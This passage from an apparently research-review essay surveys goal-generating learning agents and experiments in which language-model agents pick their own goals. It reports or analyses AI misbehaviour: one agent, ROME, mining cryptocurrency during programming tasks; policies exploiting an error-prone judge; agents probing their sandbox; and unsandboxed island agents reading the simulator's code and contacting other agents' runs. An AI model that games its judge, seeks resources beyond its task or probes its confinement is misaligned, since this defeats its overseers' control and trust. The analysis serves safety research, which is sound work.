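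According to Colas and colleagues, MEGA, from 2020, favours rare goals more strongly than Skew-Fit, and another method from the same year adds a preference for areas the agent can control. Without that preference, an agent could keep pursuing rare images on a flickering screen and learn nothing. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) also includes observations of another agent, so the learner's goals can include outcomes it has never produced.

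The hull therefore describes most single draws fairly well, but it is a poor guide to where an agent will be after a million of them. The format of the observations is a firmer limit. A code learned from images of a table can represent a puck further out than any in those images, but overshooting will never produce a goal about processors, because nothing about processors varied in the images. Colas and colleagues similarly describe goals learned from images as confined to a predefined visual space. Pointing the camera at a computer screen could widen that space more than a new sampling rule would.

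### Joysticks, a toy robot and a ball

Some of the best evidence on how agents acquire tools comes from an experiment with a real robot. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, placed a humanoid torso in front of two joysticks. The right joystick steered a small toy robot that could hit a tennis ball, while the left one controlled nothing. The ball turned on a light when it moved fast and triggered a sound when it touched the edge of the arena.

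The engineers gave the robot 15 goal modules, one for each thing it could sense. It could affect seven of these things: its hand, the joysticks, the toy robot, the ball, the light and the sound. The other eight were distractions, of which two moved at random and six never moved. A goal was a path for one of these objects to follow during a five-second arm movement. The engineers had therefore fixed the goal space, but much of it was impossible to reach, and the robot had to find out which parts it could control.

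The policy was a memory of past movements and their results. Given a goal, it looked up the movement whose result had come closest, added random variation and tried again. Each run lasted 5,000 movements, or roughly eight to ten hours. One version of the system favoured modules with high learning progress, while another chose modules at random. Other versions practised only with the ball, followed a fixed sequence of modules that the engineers had written, or moved at random without goals.

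Only the two versions that could choose among all the modules discovered the light and the sound. Practising only with the ball worked no better than moving at random, because a robot that never touches the right joystick never moves the ball and gets no information about how to move it. The fixed sequence worked in some runs but failed in those where the time for one object ran out before the robot had found the next.

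Each discovery made the next more likely. When the robot aimed at goals for its hand, it knocked the left joystick in about 10% of its attempts and almost never touched the right one. When it aimed at goals for the left joystick, it hit the right one about 5% of the time. Aiming at goals for the right joystick moved the toy robot about 15% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the hand or the left joystick. Although the left joystick was useless as a tool, practising with it helped the robot find the right joystick, which could move the toy.

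Choosing modules by learning progress worked about as well as choosing them at random, and with only three runs of each, Forestier and colleagues could not tell the two apart. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for having many kinds of goal than for any particular way of choosing among them.

In a 2022 expanded version of the paper, Forestier, Portelas and colleagues added a simulated arm with magnetic and Velcro sticks, and a Minecraft world where a pickaxe breaks the blocks in front of a cart. They again found that agents with many kinds of goal learned to control a target object far more efficiently than agents that practised only on that object. To preserve partial successes, an agent that had grasped a stick and shifted a toy varied only the part of the movement after the toy began to move, so that its next attempt would not miss the stick.

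These agents learned skills that let them reach further goals, but they were not motivated by the prospect of reaching those goals. The robot first practised with the right joystick for its own sake, because the joystick had its own module, and no part of the system predicted that it would be useful. When the robot later pursued a goal involving the ball, its memory returned movements that pushed the joystick, which then became a means to that goal.

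### When better reach leads to more reach

The chain suggests a feedback loop, since each object the robot can control makes the next one easier to find. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* describes children's "ratcheting discoveries", such as learning to stack objects and use them as tools. Such growth can compound for a while. Suppose a world contains 1,000 outcomes and an agent can produce 10 of them. In each round, the number of new outcomes it finds is half the number it can already produce, multiplied by the fraction of all outcomes still undiscovered. It gains 5 outcomes in the first round, about 125 in the twelfth and 3 in the twentieth. Someone who saw only the first twelve rounds might expect the growth to continue.

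In the robot experiment, the chain ended at the light and the sound. Nothing on the table could lengthen the robot's arm, enlarge its memory or bring in new objects. The joysticks returned to their starting positions after each movement, so the robot could gain skill with tools but not collect them. For the loop to continue, some tool would have to add new outcomes faster than the agent used them up, as a network connection might.

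Whether an agent has an incentive to keep widening its range of goals depends on what its policy is rewarded for. In RIG, Goal GAN and Skew-Fit, the policy earns its reward for reaching, or getting close to, the goal it receives. Having more goals to choose from does not raise that reward. The range widens in separate steps, when RIG retrains its encoder, Goal GAN's generator learns from new labels, or Skew-Fit fits its goal model to reweighted data. Pong and colleagues' joint objective for Skew-Fit includes the variety of goals, but the policy's reward covers only the part that depends on reaching them.

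A policy trained to maximize reward across episodes might even learn to keep its goal space narrow. Suppose it reaches 100 familiar goals 99% of the time, and opening a door would add 100 goals that it can reach only 30% of the time. If the generator draws all 200 equally often, the average success rate falls to about 65%, and practice can at best restore it, so the policy would earn more reward by leaving the door shut. The third assumption in the Skew-Fit theorem excludes the extreme case, a policy that ignores its goals and stays in one state. A system that learned its goals from that behaviour would soon propose only that state, and the policy would always succeed. Ordinary training does little to encourage this, because it counts only the reward within the current episode, and ignoring the goal lowers that reward.

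Rewarding learning progress has the opposite effect. The room behind the door offers up to 0.7 of progress on each of 100 goals, or 70 in total, while the familiar goals offer at most 1 in total. A component that was rewarded for its total progress over its lifetime, and could act on the world, would have a reason to open the door and acquire the tools needed to open it. In the robot experiment, the component rewarded for learning progress could only choose which module to practise. It also tracked progress in each module separately, so practice with the joystick received no credit for later progress with the ball.

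Even without a reward for widening the goal space, the policy's instrumental goals change as its goals do. The policy has no use for a joystick while its goals concern only its hand, but once the generator starts to draw goals for the ball, the joystick is the only way to earn a better reward. Designers who check which tools an agent has reason to seek would have to repeat the check as the goal space grows.

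The same analysis applies to computing power. The learning program ran on two Raspberry Pi computers, which were not among the robot's 15 objects. Suppose one of the objects had been a switch that connected a third computer and sped up learning in every module. The system would have rewarded practice with the switch only for progress at moving it, and that progress would have stopped once the robot could flip the switch reliably. To reward the extra computer's effect on learning, the system would have to add up progress across all modules over a long period. That total would still be at most 1 per goal, so the computer would lose its value as the robot ran out of goals to master, unless it also brought new ones within reach.

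## Do goals written in language remove the limit?

The robot with the joysticks ran out of new goals because its engineers had listed only 15 things for it to move. A list of sentences can grow without end, since anyone can lengthen a sentence with "and" or "after that". But if the goal-achievement function always gives a longer sentence the same score as an earlier one, the two describe the same task, and the longer sentence is not a new goal.

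### More goals than anyone could list

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained to play games in XLand, a set of simulated 3D worlds. Each goal is a logical formula built from simple relations among players, floors, and objects in three colours and four shapes. A relation can be that one thing is near or on another, or that a player sees or holds something. Relations joined with "and" form an option, and options joined with "or" form a goal. For instance, a goal might require a player to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. The player gets a reward of 1 for each step at which the formula is true, so the total reward in a 900-step game is at most 900.

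With about 200 relations available, there are 1,313,400 ways to pick three for an option, so there are at most 1,313,400³, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, goals with three such options. Some of these are duplicates, but the paper's lower bound is still about 2 × 10¹⁷.

Allowing longer formulas would not make the set of distinct goals infinite. About half of the relations are negations of the others, which leaves roughly 100 separate facts about any moment of play. These can be true or false in at most 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a goal only determines which combinations are rewarded. There are at most 2^(2¹⁰⁰) ways to do that, an enormous but finite number, so beyond some length every formula expresses the same goal as a shorter one. For example, "see a purple sphere or don't see one" is the same goal as "hold a yellow cube or don't hold one", because every situation satisfies both.

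The size of the set did help produce broad ability. The trained agents scored in every test task that people could solve, and their skills carried over to games they had never practised, such as hide-and-seek. They also learned to experiment and use objects as simple tools. But none of the 200 relations involves a computer, so no formula, however long, could reward an agent for obtaining one.

### How IMAGINE builds sentences it has never heard

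Engineers wrote XLand's relations in advance. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) presents IMAGINE, a system that starts with no goals and learns them from descriptions of its own behaviour. Its agent is a hand that moves across a flat world containing three objects at a time, drawn from 32 types. The hand can grasp objects, and it can make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies.

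After each episode, a simulated caregiver describes what the agent achieved, such as grasping a red cat. The agent adds "grasp red cat" to its list of goals. It also trains its goal-achievement function on these descriptions, counting goals the caregiver mentions as successes and known goals the caregiver leaves out as failures.

The agent then invents goals by swapping words. If it has heard two sentences that differ in a single word, such as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. From "grasp green tree" it can then form "grow green tree", which it has never heard. This new goal describes an outcome the agent may never have seen, whereas goals learned from images mostly stay near the convex hull of past experience.

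The world allows 256 goals. The caregiver never mentions 64 of them, which serve as a test. From the other 192, the swapping rule produces 136 new sentences, including 56 of the 64 test goals. Agents that practised on imagined goals succeeded at 76% of attempts on the test goals, compared with 51% for agents that did not.

The agents' behavior with plants shows where the improvement came from. The agents had heard that they could grow animals, which need food or water, but not that they could grow plants, which need only water. At first they brought plants food and water equally often. Their goal-achievement function rewarded them only when the plant grew, so once they began setting themselves goals about plants, they learned to bring water more often.

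The benefit depended on the quality of the imagined sentences. Test results did not improve significantly when the agent imagined only random strings of known words. They also did not improve significantly when it used the full imagined list plus one random string for each sentence on the list that was not a test goal. With half of the imagined goals removed, the agent still improved significantly, and the gain extended to similar goals it had not imagined. The benefit also depended on the policy's design. A version that did not process each object separately succeeded at about 15% of test attempts with or without imagination.

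Of the 80 other sentences the rule produces, some are nonsense, such as "go bottom top", and the rest are impossible, such as "grow red lamp". Agents did carry supplies to the furniture, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child feeding a doll. The rule also misses some possible goals. The agent can grasp a flower, but the caregiver never uses the word "flower", so no swap can produce the eight test goals that contain it. And since swapping words never makes a sentence longer, the total stays below 350 sentences.

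The agent also judges its success less accurately when the goal is a new sentence. In a separate test, its goal-achievement function scored 0.98 on familiar goals and 0.64 on new ones. A perfect score is 1, and both missed successes and false alarms lower it.

### A language model that proposes, describes and judges

A pretrained language model can supply a far larger vocabulary. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes LMA3, a system that uses ChatGPT in three roles. As goal generator, it reads a record of the last episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, then proposes a harder goal and splits it into two to four of the known ones. As relabeller, it reads what the agent did and describes up to ten goals the agent achieved, intentionally or not. As judge, it decides whether the agent really achieved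 them.

The LMA3 agent works in a text-based kitchen with seven ingredients, seven pieces of furniture and four tools, and can take 25 actions per episode. In 10,000 episodes, it collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions. Many were plain, such as slicing a yellow potato, but others used ideas absent from the kitchen's own text, such as wasting food or tidying up. The agent also learned nearly all of 69 goals that people had written for the same kitchen, without ever receiving the list. A word-swapping rule like IMAGINE's would have added nothing useful to those 69, since it could form only goals already on the list or nonsense such as "open the parsley".

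The figure of 9,000 descriptions overstates the variety of goals, because "grab the knife" and "pick up the knife" count as two. Most of the variety came from describing past behaviour. Adding the goal generator after 4,000 episodes raised the number of different goals only slightly, while giving the relabeller 11 more imaginative examples raised it more. The complex goals that the generator proposed were all recipes of some kind. Colas and colleagues attribute this to how narrow the kitchen environment is, and they expect the environment to become the main bottleneck as the other parts improve.

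The paper calls the set of goals "virtually unbounded" because it includes everything that language can express. But the agent's possible behavior in the kitchen is bounded. It always starts from the same state and has between 30 and 50 actions available at each step, so there are about 10⁴⁰ possible episodes. The language model can describe each episode in endlessly many ways, but new descriptions don't increase the number of possible episodes.

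To check the judge, the researchers labelled 100 episodes by hand. The judge rejected 9% of the real successes and accepted 9% of the failures. A policy with a true success rate of p would therefore receive an average score of

0.91p + 0.09(1 − p) = 0.09 + 0.82p,

which is 0.09 for a policy that always fails and 0.91 for one that always succeeds. A policy could get closer to 1 by learning which performances the judge reliably accepts, whether or not they reach the goal. LMA3's memory makes this a practical concern. For each goal it keeps only the shortest accepted sequence of actions, so a shortcut that the judge accepts by mistake can replace a longer sequence that works.

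### Code and video as judges

A language model can also write each goal as a small program that computes the reward. Pourcel, Carta and colleagues (2024) generated goals this way in *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, using estimates of each goal's difficulty and learnability, and had the agent practise those on which it was making progress. In preliminary experiments, more of the goals were learnable than in a comparison system adapted from earlier work on environments written as code.

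A goal written as a program includes its own test, so it doesn't need a separate judge to interpret a sentence. The program may still test the wrong thing, and it can test only what it can read. A program that reads the position of a block can define countless goals about the block. If it could also read the number of processors on the machine, one more line of code would define a goal about computing power.

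A successor, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), also lets the language model change part of the world. It trains agents for Craftax, a survival game with an infinite map and a long sequence of tools to unlock. The model writes practice levels, each with its own starting conditions, rules and goal. The complete system averaged 48.55 in the ordinary game, compared with 41.59 for the best earlier method. When the model could choose the goals but not change the levels, the score was 42.82. Most of the benefit therefore came from making difficult skills easier to practise, for instance by starting the agent with better equipment.

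The goals are still combinations of achievements that the game's designers defined. Mitsides and colleagues write that the fixed game engine "bounds the scope of invention", because the model can rearrange the game's mechanics but cannot invent new ones. Unusually, their reward grows with the agent's skill. The bonus for reaching a goal is at least twice the agent's average score in the full game during the previous training cycle. The system sets the bonus between cycles, so the agent cannot raise an episode's bonus during that episode.

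A model can also score an agent's attempts from video instead of code or transcripts. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested an agent in a video game it had never trained on. One copy of the Gemini model set tasks that looked achievable from the agent's current position, and another scored recordings of its attempts from 0 to 100. On a fixed list of tasks, the agent at first scored above 50, the mark for success, on fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of practice, it did so on all of them. When Gemini chose the tasks, the agent progressed far enough to build a shelter within an hour.

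*SIMA 2* suggests that such an agent could invent and learn tasks endlessly. The experiments support only the narrower claim that it can improve without human demonstrations in a game it has never seen and in photorealistic worlds that another model generates. In every case the agent acts through a keyboard and mouse, and people choose what the keyboard and mouse control.

### MAGELLAN and 19.5 million goals

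When there are thousands of written goals, the agent will have hardly tried most of them, which makes learning progress difficult to measure. MAGELLAN, by Gaven and colleagues, predicts it instead. They tested the system in Little-Zoo, a text world with six pieces of furniture, six plants, six herbivores, six carnivores and water, which makes 25 things in all. A goal consists of an instruction (grasp or grow), the thing it applies to, and the four things present in the scene, so there are

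2 × 25 × 25⁴ = 19,531,250

goals. About 92% of them are impossible, for example because the agent has to grow a carrot in a scene without water. The possible ones build on each other. A plant needs water, a herbivore needs a grown plant, and a carnivore needs a grown herbivore. Grasping something takes at least two actions and growing a carnivore at least ten.

MAGELLAN trains two versions of a small language model. One is the policy. The other reads a goal g and outputs C(g), its estimate of the policy's current chance of success, which it learns from the results of the last 5,000 episodes. The system also saves older copies of this predictor and calculates

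progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|.

It then selects some goals at random and the rest in proportion to this number. The random share starts at 100% and falls to 20%. Since the predictor learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, an attempt to grow one plant also changes the predictor's estimates for other plants, including some that the agent has never tried to grow.

The researchers compared MAGELLAN with four other ways of estimating absolute learning progress (ALP). Methods marked EK (expert knowledge) rely on groups of related goals that people define in advance.

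| Method | Source of the estimate | Extra test episodes | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eval-ALP | Regular tests on every goal | Very many | No |
| EK-Eval-ALP | Regular tests on a sample from each group | Many | Yes |
| Online-ALP | Past attempts at the same goal | None | No |
| EK-Online-ALP | Past attempts at any goal in the group | None | Yes |
| MAGELLAN | Predictions learned from recent attempts | None | No |

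The main experiment used a sample of 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and only 0.1% involved growing carnivores. It left out the two methods that need extra tests, because those tests would have taken too much computation, and added a generator that chose goals at random. Among the methods without expert groups, only MAGELLAN produced an agent that succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category after 500,000 episodes. EK-Online-ALP learned faster, largely because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, which it could easily ignore. Online-ALP had too little information about each goal, since 500,000 episodes allow an average of only 20 attempts per goal.

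MAGELLAN also predicted success rates reasonably well for goals outside the training set. Its estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for EK-Online-ALP and 0.53 for Online-ALP, which assigns a success rate of zero to any goal it has not encountered. MAGELLAN did worst on carnivores, where it was off by 0.30 because it overestimated how well the policy's skill would transfer.

The progress signal fades once the agent has mastered every goal it can reach, because its predicted success rates stop changing. Gaven and colleagues did not test complete mastery separately, but the fading follows from the formula, apart from any noise in the predictions. Only about 5,000 of the 25,000 goals were possible, so the agent's total net progress could not exceed about 5,000.

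Measured progress did fall to zero on every goal before the agent had finished learning. At that point, it had mastered grasping and growing plants but had not begun to learn about herbivores or carnivores. A generator that follows progress receives the same signal here as it would if the agent had nothing left to learn. Only random draws can then restart learning, and with the full set of 19.5 million goals, these found new areas of progress too slowly for the available computing budget. Adding more sentences to a goal space can therefore make learning stall sooner if most of them are impossible.

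### Where variety levelled off

Language models that write their own practice problems have reached similar plateaus. They use the proposer and solver arrangement described earlier, usually with one model in both roles. According to *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), the variety of the proposer's problems stops growing early in training, at about the same time as the solver stops improving. Standard measures, which compare the wording of problems, don't detect this. A method that kept the problems varied raised the results of a solver with 8 billion parameters by 4.4 points on average, so the lack of variety was at least partly limiting the solver.

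*R-Diverse* (2026) addresses the same illusion, in which questions look different but offer little new to learn. With its corrections, problems kept getting harder for five rounds. The first-round solver correctly answered 55% of the first-round questions but only 41% of the fifth-round questions. Five rounds are too few to show whether the growth would last. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, reports that smaller models often stop improving after a few rounds, while larger ones improve more slowly but for longer. Part of the limit therefore comes from the model, and using a larger model may raise the limit without removing it.

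*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) explains why a huge vocabulary helps less than one might expect. A proposer mostly suggests tasks that its training made probable, so it favours tidy, familiar tasks and neglects rare ones. In subjects without an automatic checker, it can't measure how often the solver succeeds, so its tasks may vary between trivial and far too hard.

### Four tests for a goal

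A sentence must meet four conditions to drive an agent as a goal. The system must be able to express it, the goal generator must propose it, the agent must be able to achieve it, and the judge must be able to tell whether the agent has done so. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists related conditions for useful practice tasks, which should be solvable, varied and matched to the model's current ability.

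A goal can pass some of these tests and fail others. IMAGINE's agent can grasp a flower but never proposes to. It also proposes growing a lamp, which it can never achieve. In LMA3, the language model can express almost anything, but the generator's complex proposals were all recipes, and the judge was wrong about 9% of the time.

The table applies the tests to the goal "obtain more computing power". The last row describes a language-model agent that can run commands on a computer, like the agents in the security incidents.

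| System | Can express it | Proposes it | Can judge it | Can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLand | No | No | No | No |
| IMAGINE | No | No | No | No |
| LMA3 | Yes | Unlikely, given prompts about a kitchen | Only from the kitchen's text | No |
| Goals as code, in a game | Only if the code can read the machine's state | Unlikely, given prompts about the game | Yes, if the code can read the machine's state | Only if the game gives access to the machine |
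| Agent that can run commands | Yes | Depends on its prompt and training | Yes, by counting processors | Depends on its permissions |

Writing goals in language changes the first column, but the other three columns depend mostly on what people connect to the system and ask it to do. The proposers in these experiments are all instructed to suggest tasks, whereas *Is this machine playing?* observes whether agents set themselves tasks unprompted.

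The goal "Rewrite your own learning rule" is just as easy to express but much harder to judge. A program can check whether a file has changed, but testing whether the new rule is better requires training with both versions and comparing the results. If the agents trained with each version succeed about half the time, distinguishing a gain of 5 percentage points from chance takes roughly 800 attempts per version. A judge that checked only the file would reward any edit, including a harmful one. Reaching the goal also requires permission to change the training code, which the self-editing agents described earlier did not have.

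The fourth test also affects the second. A generator that selects goals by learning progress rarely selects ones the agent never reaches, so it would rarely select "obtain more computing power" while the agent had no way to do it. If someone then gave the agent a network connection and it succeeded a few times by chance, its success rate would rise, and the generator would select that goal more often. Selecting goals by learning progress therefore gives no protection once the agent has the means to reach such a goal.

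Even then, a single sentence has a limited effect. If the goal is to obtain more computing power, an agent that starts with eight processors achieves it as soon as it has nine, and its progress on that goal can never total more than 1. Writing numbers into the goals can extend the list indefinitely, to ten processors, eleven and so on. Each is a separate goal as long as the judge can count that far, and each has to pass the other three tests.

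The tests apply when an agent seeks computing power as a goal in its own right. An agent can also seek computing power as a means to another goal, without a generator proposing it or a judge recognising it. Mining cryptocurrency was not part of ROME's training tasks, but ROME had processors and could run commands.

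## What do agents pursue when they choose their own goals?

ROME began mining cryptocurrency while it had programming tasks to do, so we can't infer from its case what such an agent would do with no task. Several researchers have tested this by giving language-model agents tools and memory but no assignment. Their experiments are evidence about whether an agent free to choose its goals would propose ones such as getting more computing power or rewriting itself. None of the researchers trained an agent on a competence reward, so the agents had only the tendencies from their developers' earlier training and whatever the researchers wrote in the prompt.

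### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a database for notes and a way to message a human operator, and told them in a prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model did three runs of ten cycles, for 18 runs in all. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the next cycle began from that note.

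In seven runs the agent gave itself a project. One agent, using OpenAI's o3, studied how ants find routes and invented a route-finding algorithm in which the ants also leave warning scents. It couldn't run the code it wrote, but it found four bugs by working through it step by step. In four runs the agent experimented on itself. For example, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It started by reading its own notes instead, then tried to explain why. In the remaining seven runs the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

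The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, while Grok 4 followed a different pattern each time. This consistency is less striking than it looks, because Szeider set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, at 0.2 or lower. Repeated runs tend to be similar at such settings.

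The agents sent the operator about 79 messages in total but never asked for more capabilities, and none tried to keep running after its session ended. This is some evidence that these models had no strong tendency to seek resources for their own sake. But ten cycles is a short time, and the prompt had already suggested something to do by describing the agent as "designed for continuous exploration".

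Agents did less in a much larger experiment. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, most of them small or more than a year old, folders of invented public-service records such as a hospital's staffing tables. The folders contained unfinished business, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the data. The agents could read and write files and run Python code for up to 50 turns. In 1,800 of the runs, the prompt was open, such as "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but wrote something or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When the prompt named a task, they produced something in 86.0% of runs.

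In about a third of the open runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. Telling agents to look at the files and see what needed doing made little difference, but results varied widely by model. Gemma 3 12B never produced anything in an open run, while Apertus 8B produced something in 90% of its runs, though more than half of them left only boilerplate.

Agents tested the limits of their sandbox in 0.7% of all turns, mostly by reasoning about software libraries that the sandbox blocked. Kozachek and Srivastava compared these results with 1,000 runs in a nearly empty folder. Under open prompts, agents in the nearly empty folder tested the limits in 0.87 turns per run, compared with 0.34 for agents that had records to read. An agent with little else to do may therefore pay more attention to its surroundings, including its restrictions.

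An agent may keep acting without having a goal. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx" when agents were partway through tasks in text games and a simulated shop. The agents often carried on, sometimes after acknowledging that the task was missing. Their recent actions and current surroundings were enough to suggest a next step.

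### Familiar tasks and easy ones

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had an agent propose a task at the start of each run, then try to solve it by writing and running code. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and had tools to list, read and write files. Over many runs without supervision, it made a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that recognise square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the agent's choices to how common such tasks are in the model's training data.

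The agent often repeated itself because it sometimes failed to record that it had done a task, or recorded the result without the task, and then proposed the same task in the next run. Its tasks varied most when the prompt told it to store the task, action and outcome together. It explored the files around it only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones.

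Those files included the agent's own source code, because it ran in the directory that held its implementation. It could find and read the code, but apparently didn't recognise it as its own. It correctly answered questions in which the program was described as someone else's, but failed when the questions were about the agent itself. An agent that can access its own code but doesn't connect it with itself has little opportunity to modify itself deliberately.

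*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 free-choice rounds, the player picked one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe. People picked the easier potions, which had two ingredients instead of four, 61% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B favoured them more strongly, and most models were also more likely than people to repeat their previous choice.

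GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B had higher success rates than people in the free rounds but did worse in a surprise test that covered every potion, because they had kept brewing potions they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more and scored almost perfectly on the potions it had been free to practise. A reward for success can encourage an agent to set easy goals, but these models tended to choose easy goals even though success earned them only a message that the recipe was right.

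### Thirty hours on an island

The most detailed record of self-chosen goals comes from *Is this machine playing?*, in which Cloos, Norelli and colleagues gave an agent a simulated body on a small island. The agent was Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It read text descriptions of the island and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire. Thirteen copies of the agent each spent 30 hours there alone, all from the same starting conditions.

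Every hour, the software restored the island to its original state and cleared the agent's conversation. Only the agent's files remained, including a diary of events and a file of techniques and beliefs. Each session opened with the message "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted. A separate file described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of learning.

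The agents built towers, bowled with the rock, used the ring as a basketball hoop, and arranged cubes into letters and constellations. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire, one in its second hour and another in its thirtieth. The top was too high to reach by jumping from the platform below, so they pursued small instrumental goals first, such as stacking cubes against the Spire or using the rock as a step. Their final goals were mostly arbitrary challenges with a clear end, such as placing a cube on each of the island's eleven flat-topped hills in one session. The researchers report that no agent invented a single objective and pursued it for the whole 30 hours.

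Nobody scored these goals, so each agent judged its own success. One agent recorded 50 cycles of juggling two cubes, then noticed that they had taken 2.4 seconds in total, less than the 2.6 seconds or so that a single throw takes to go up and come down. Its program had been catching each cube again just after releasing it. The agent corrected its notes, changed the timing and juggled for ten real cycles, which took 30.7 seconds. A policy trained to maximise the number of recorded cycles would have been rewarded for keeping the faulty count.

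### How the agents learned to make blocks

If the rock hits something hard enough, up to eight new cubes appear. The researchers had built this into the island to see whether agents would discover it, and almost all of the 13 did.

To test what the agents had learned, the researchers then gave the 13 experienced agents four one-hour tasks, and gave the same tasks to 13 newcomers whose notes were blank. One task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The original twelve cubes are enough for only two. Eight of the experienced agents (62%) built more than two, compared with two of the newcomers (15%). The best experienced agent built 16 towers, which takes 80 blocks, so it must have made at least 68. Experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, compared with 3.5 for newcomers, but the two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

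The model's weights never changed, so any advantage had to come from the notes. To confirm this, the researchers deleted every mention of the rock technique from one agent's files, then tested that agent five times on each task. Its result on the first task fell from six towers to two, and its other scores did not change.

Mistaken notes could also limit what an agent did. One agent had recorded that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted this false belief, the agent built taller towers. Another had written that jumping was useless for climbing and not worth trying. Jumping does work, but that agent never got onto a platform in 30 hours and spent most of its time arranging cubes on the ground. A goal space learned from experience can therefore shrink as well as grow, since a mistaken note can remove a whole class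 of goals.

Six agents discovered that an object thrown during the upward part of a jump goes much higher, because it keeps some of the body's upward speed. The researchers hadn't known this was possible. When they deleted the technique from one agent's notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground. A designer who lists the means available to an agent may miss some that the agent will find by exploring.

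### Did the agents hoard blocks?

In its third hour, one agent worked out that the rock gave it "unlimited blocks" and said that this changed what it could build. In the next hour it spelled its name, EKO, with 31 cubes, at least 19 of which it had made. From hour 15 to hour 30, it laid out a different pattern every hour, including a sundial, an octagon and the constellation Orion, using only the original twelve cubes, the rock and the ring. It seems to have made extra blocks only when a project needed them.

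The agent didn't hoard cubes, but it had little reason to, because each one would vanish within the hour. The reset acts like the time limit in the detour calculation, and the agents knew about it. Near the end of one session, another agent noted that the reset would remove the 25 blocks its earlier throws had scattered, then walked among them. An agent that can make blocks whenever it likes also has less reason to store them. Habit may have played a part too, since the first agent had written a script that built a sundial from exactly twelve blocks.

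The researchers' list of activities has no category for stockpiling, so this agent's history is only an illustration. A better test would leave blocks in place between sessions and count how many more blocks the agents made than their projects used.

The agents' files lasted and grew steadily throughout the 30 hours, since the agents rarely deleted anything. This growth is poor evidence of a drive to accumulate knowledge, because the system prompt told the agents to keep their notes up to date and another message reminded them five minutes before each reset.

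Collecting an object does not prove that an agent has a use for it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to find its way through a grid. Researchers removed a locked door but left its key. The useless key still changed the agent's route and slightly worsened its performance. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

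Computing power and self-modification were largely out of reach on the island. The agents could write programs and edit their notes, but a sandbox blocked access to the simulator's code and the internet. In early runs without the sandbox, agents read the source code that defined the island, and found other agents' runs and began interacting with them. Some also inferred from the surrounding folders that they were the subjects of an experiment. The sandbox was therefore part of the reason the agents' goals stayed on the island, and their lack of interest in computing power inside it is weak evidence about what they would do elsewhere.

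### How much came from the prompt and the model

The file that described the agent as curious seems not to have mattered much. The researchers ran five more agents without it and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. But these agents still had the templates for their notes and received the message asking them to continue doing whatever they wanted, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have stayed active without being pushed. The researchers had added the hourly reset partly because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

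Changing the model made a larger difference. Five GPT-5.5 agents and five Kimi K2.6 agents had the full prompt, including the description of a curious agent, but took up far fewer activities than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported arranging cubes into a pattern. An AI judge found an average of 38 episodes of play per Claude agent, 15 per GPT-5.5 agent and 22 per Kimi agent. Each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, so the software may explain part of the gap. Among Claude models, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each of four signs of play, such as make-believe and inventing rules.

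The models' weights stayed frozen in these experiments, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the goals reflect how companies had trained the models and what the researchers put in the prompts and environments. An agent trained for a long time on rewards for mastering its own goals might choose very differently.

### An agent that chooses how to improve itself

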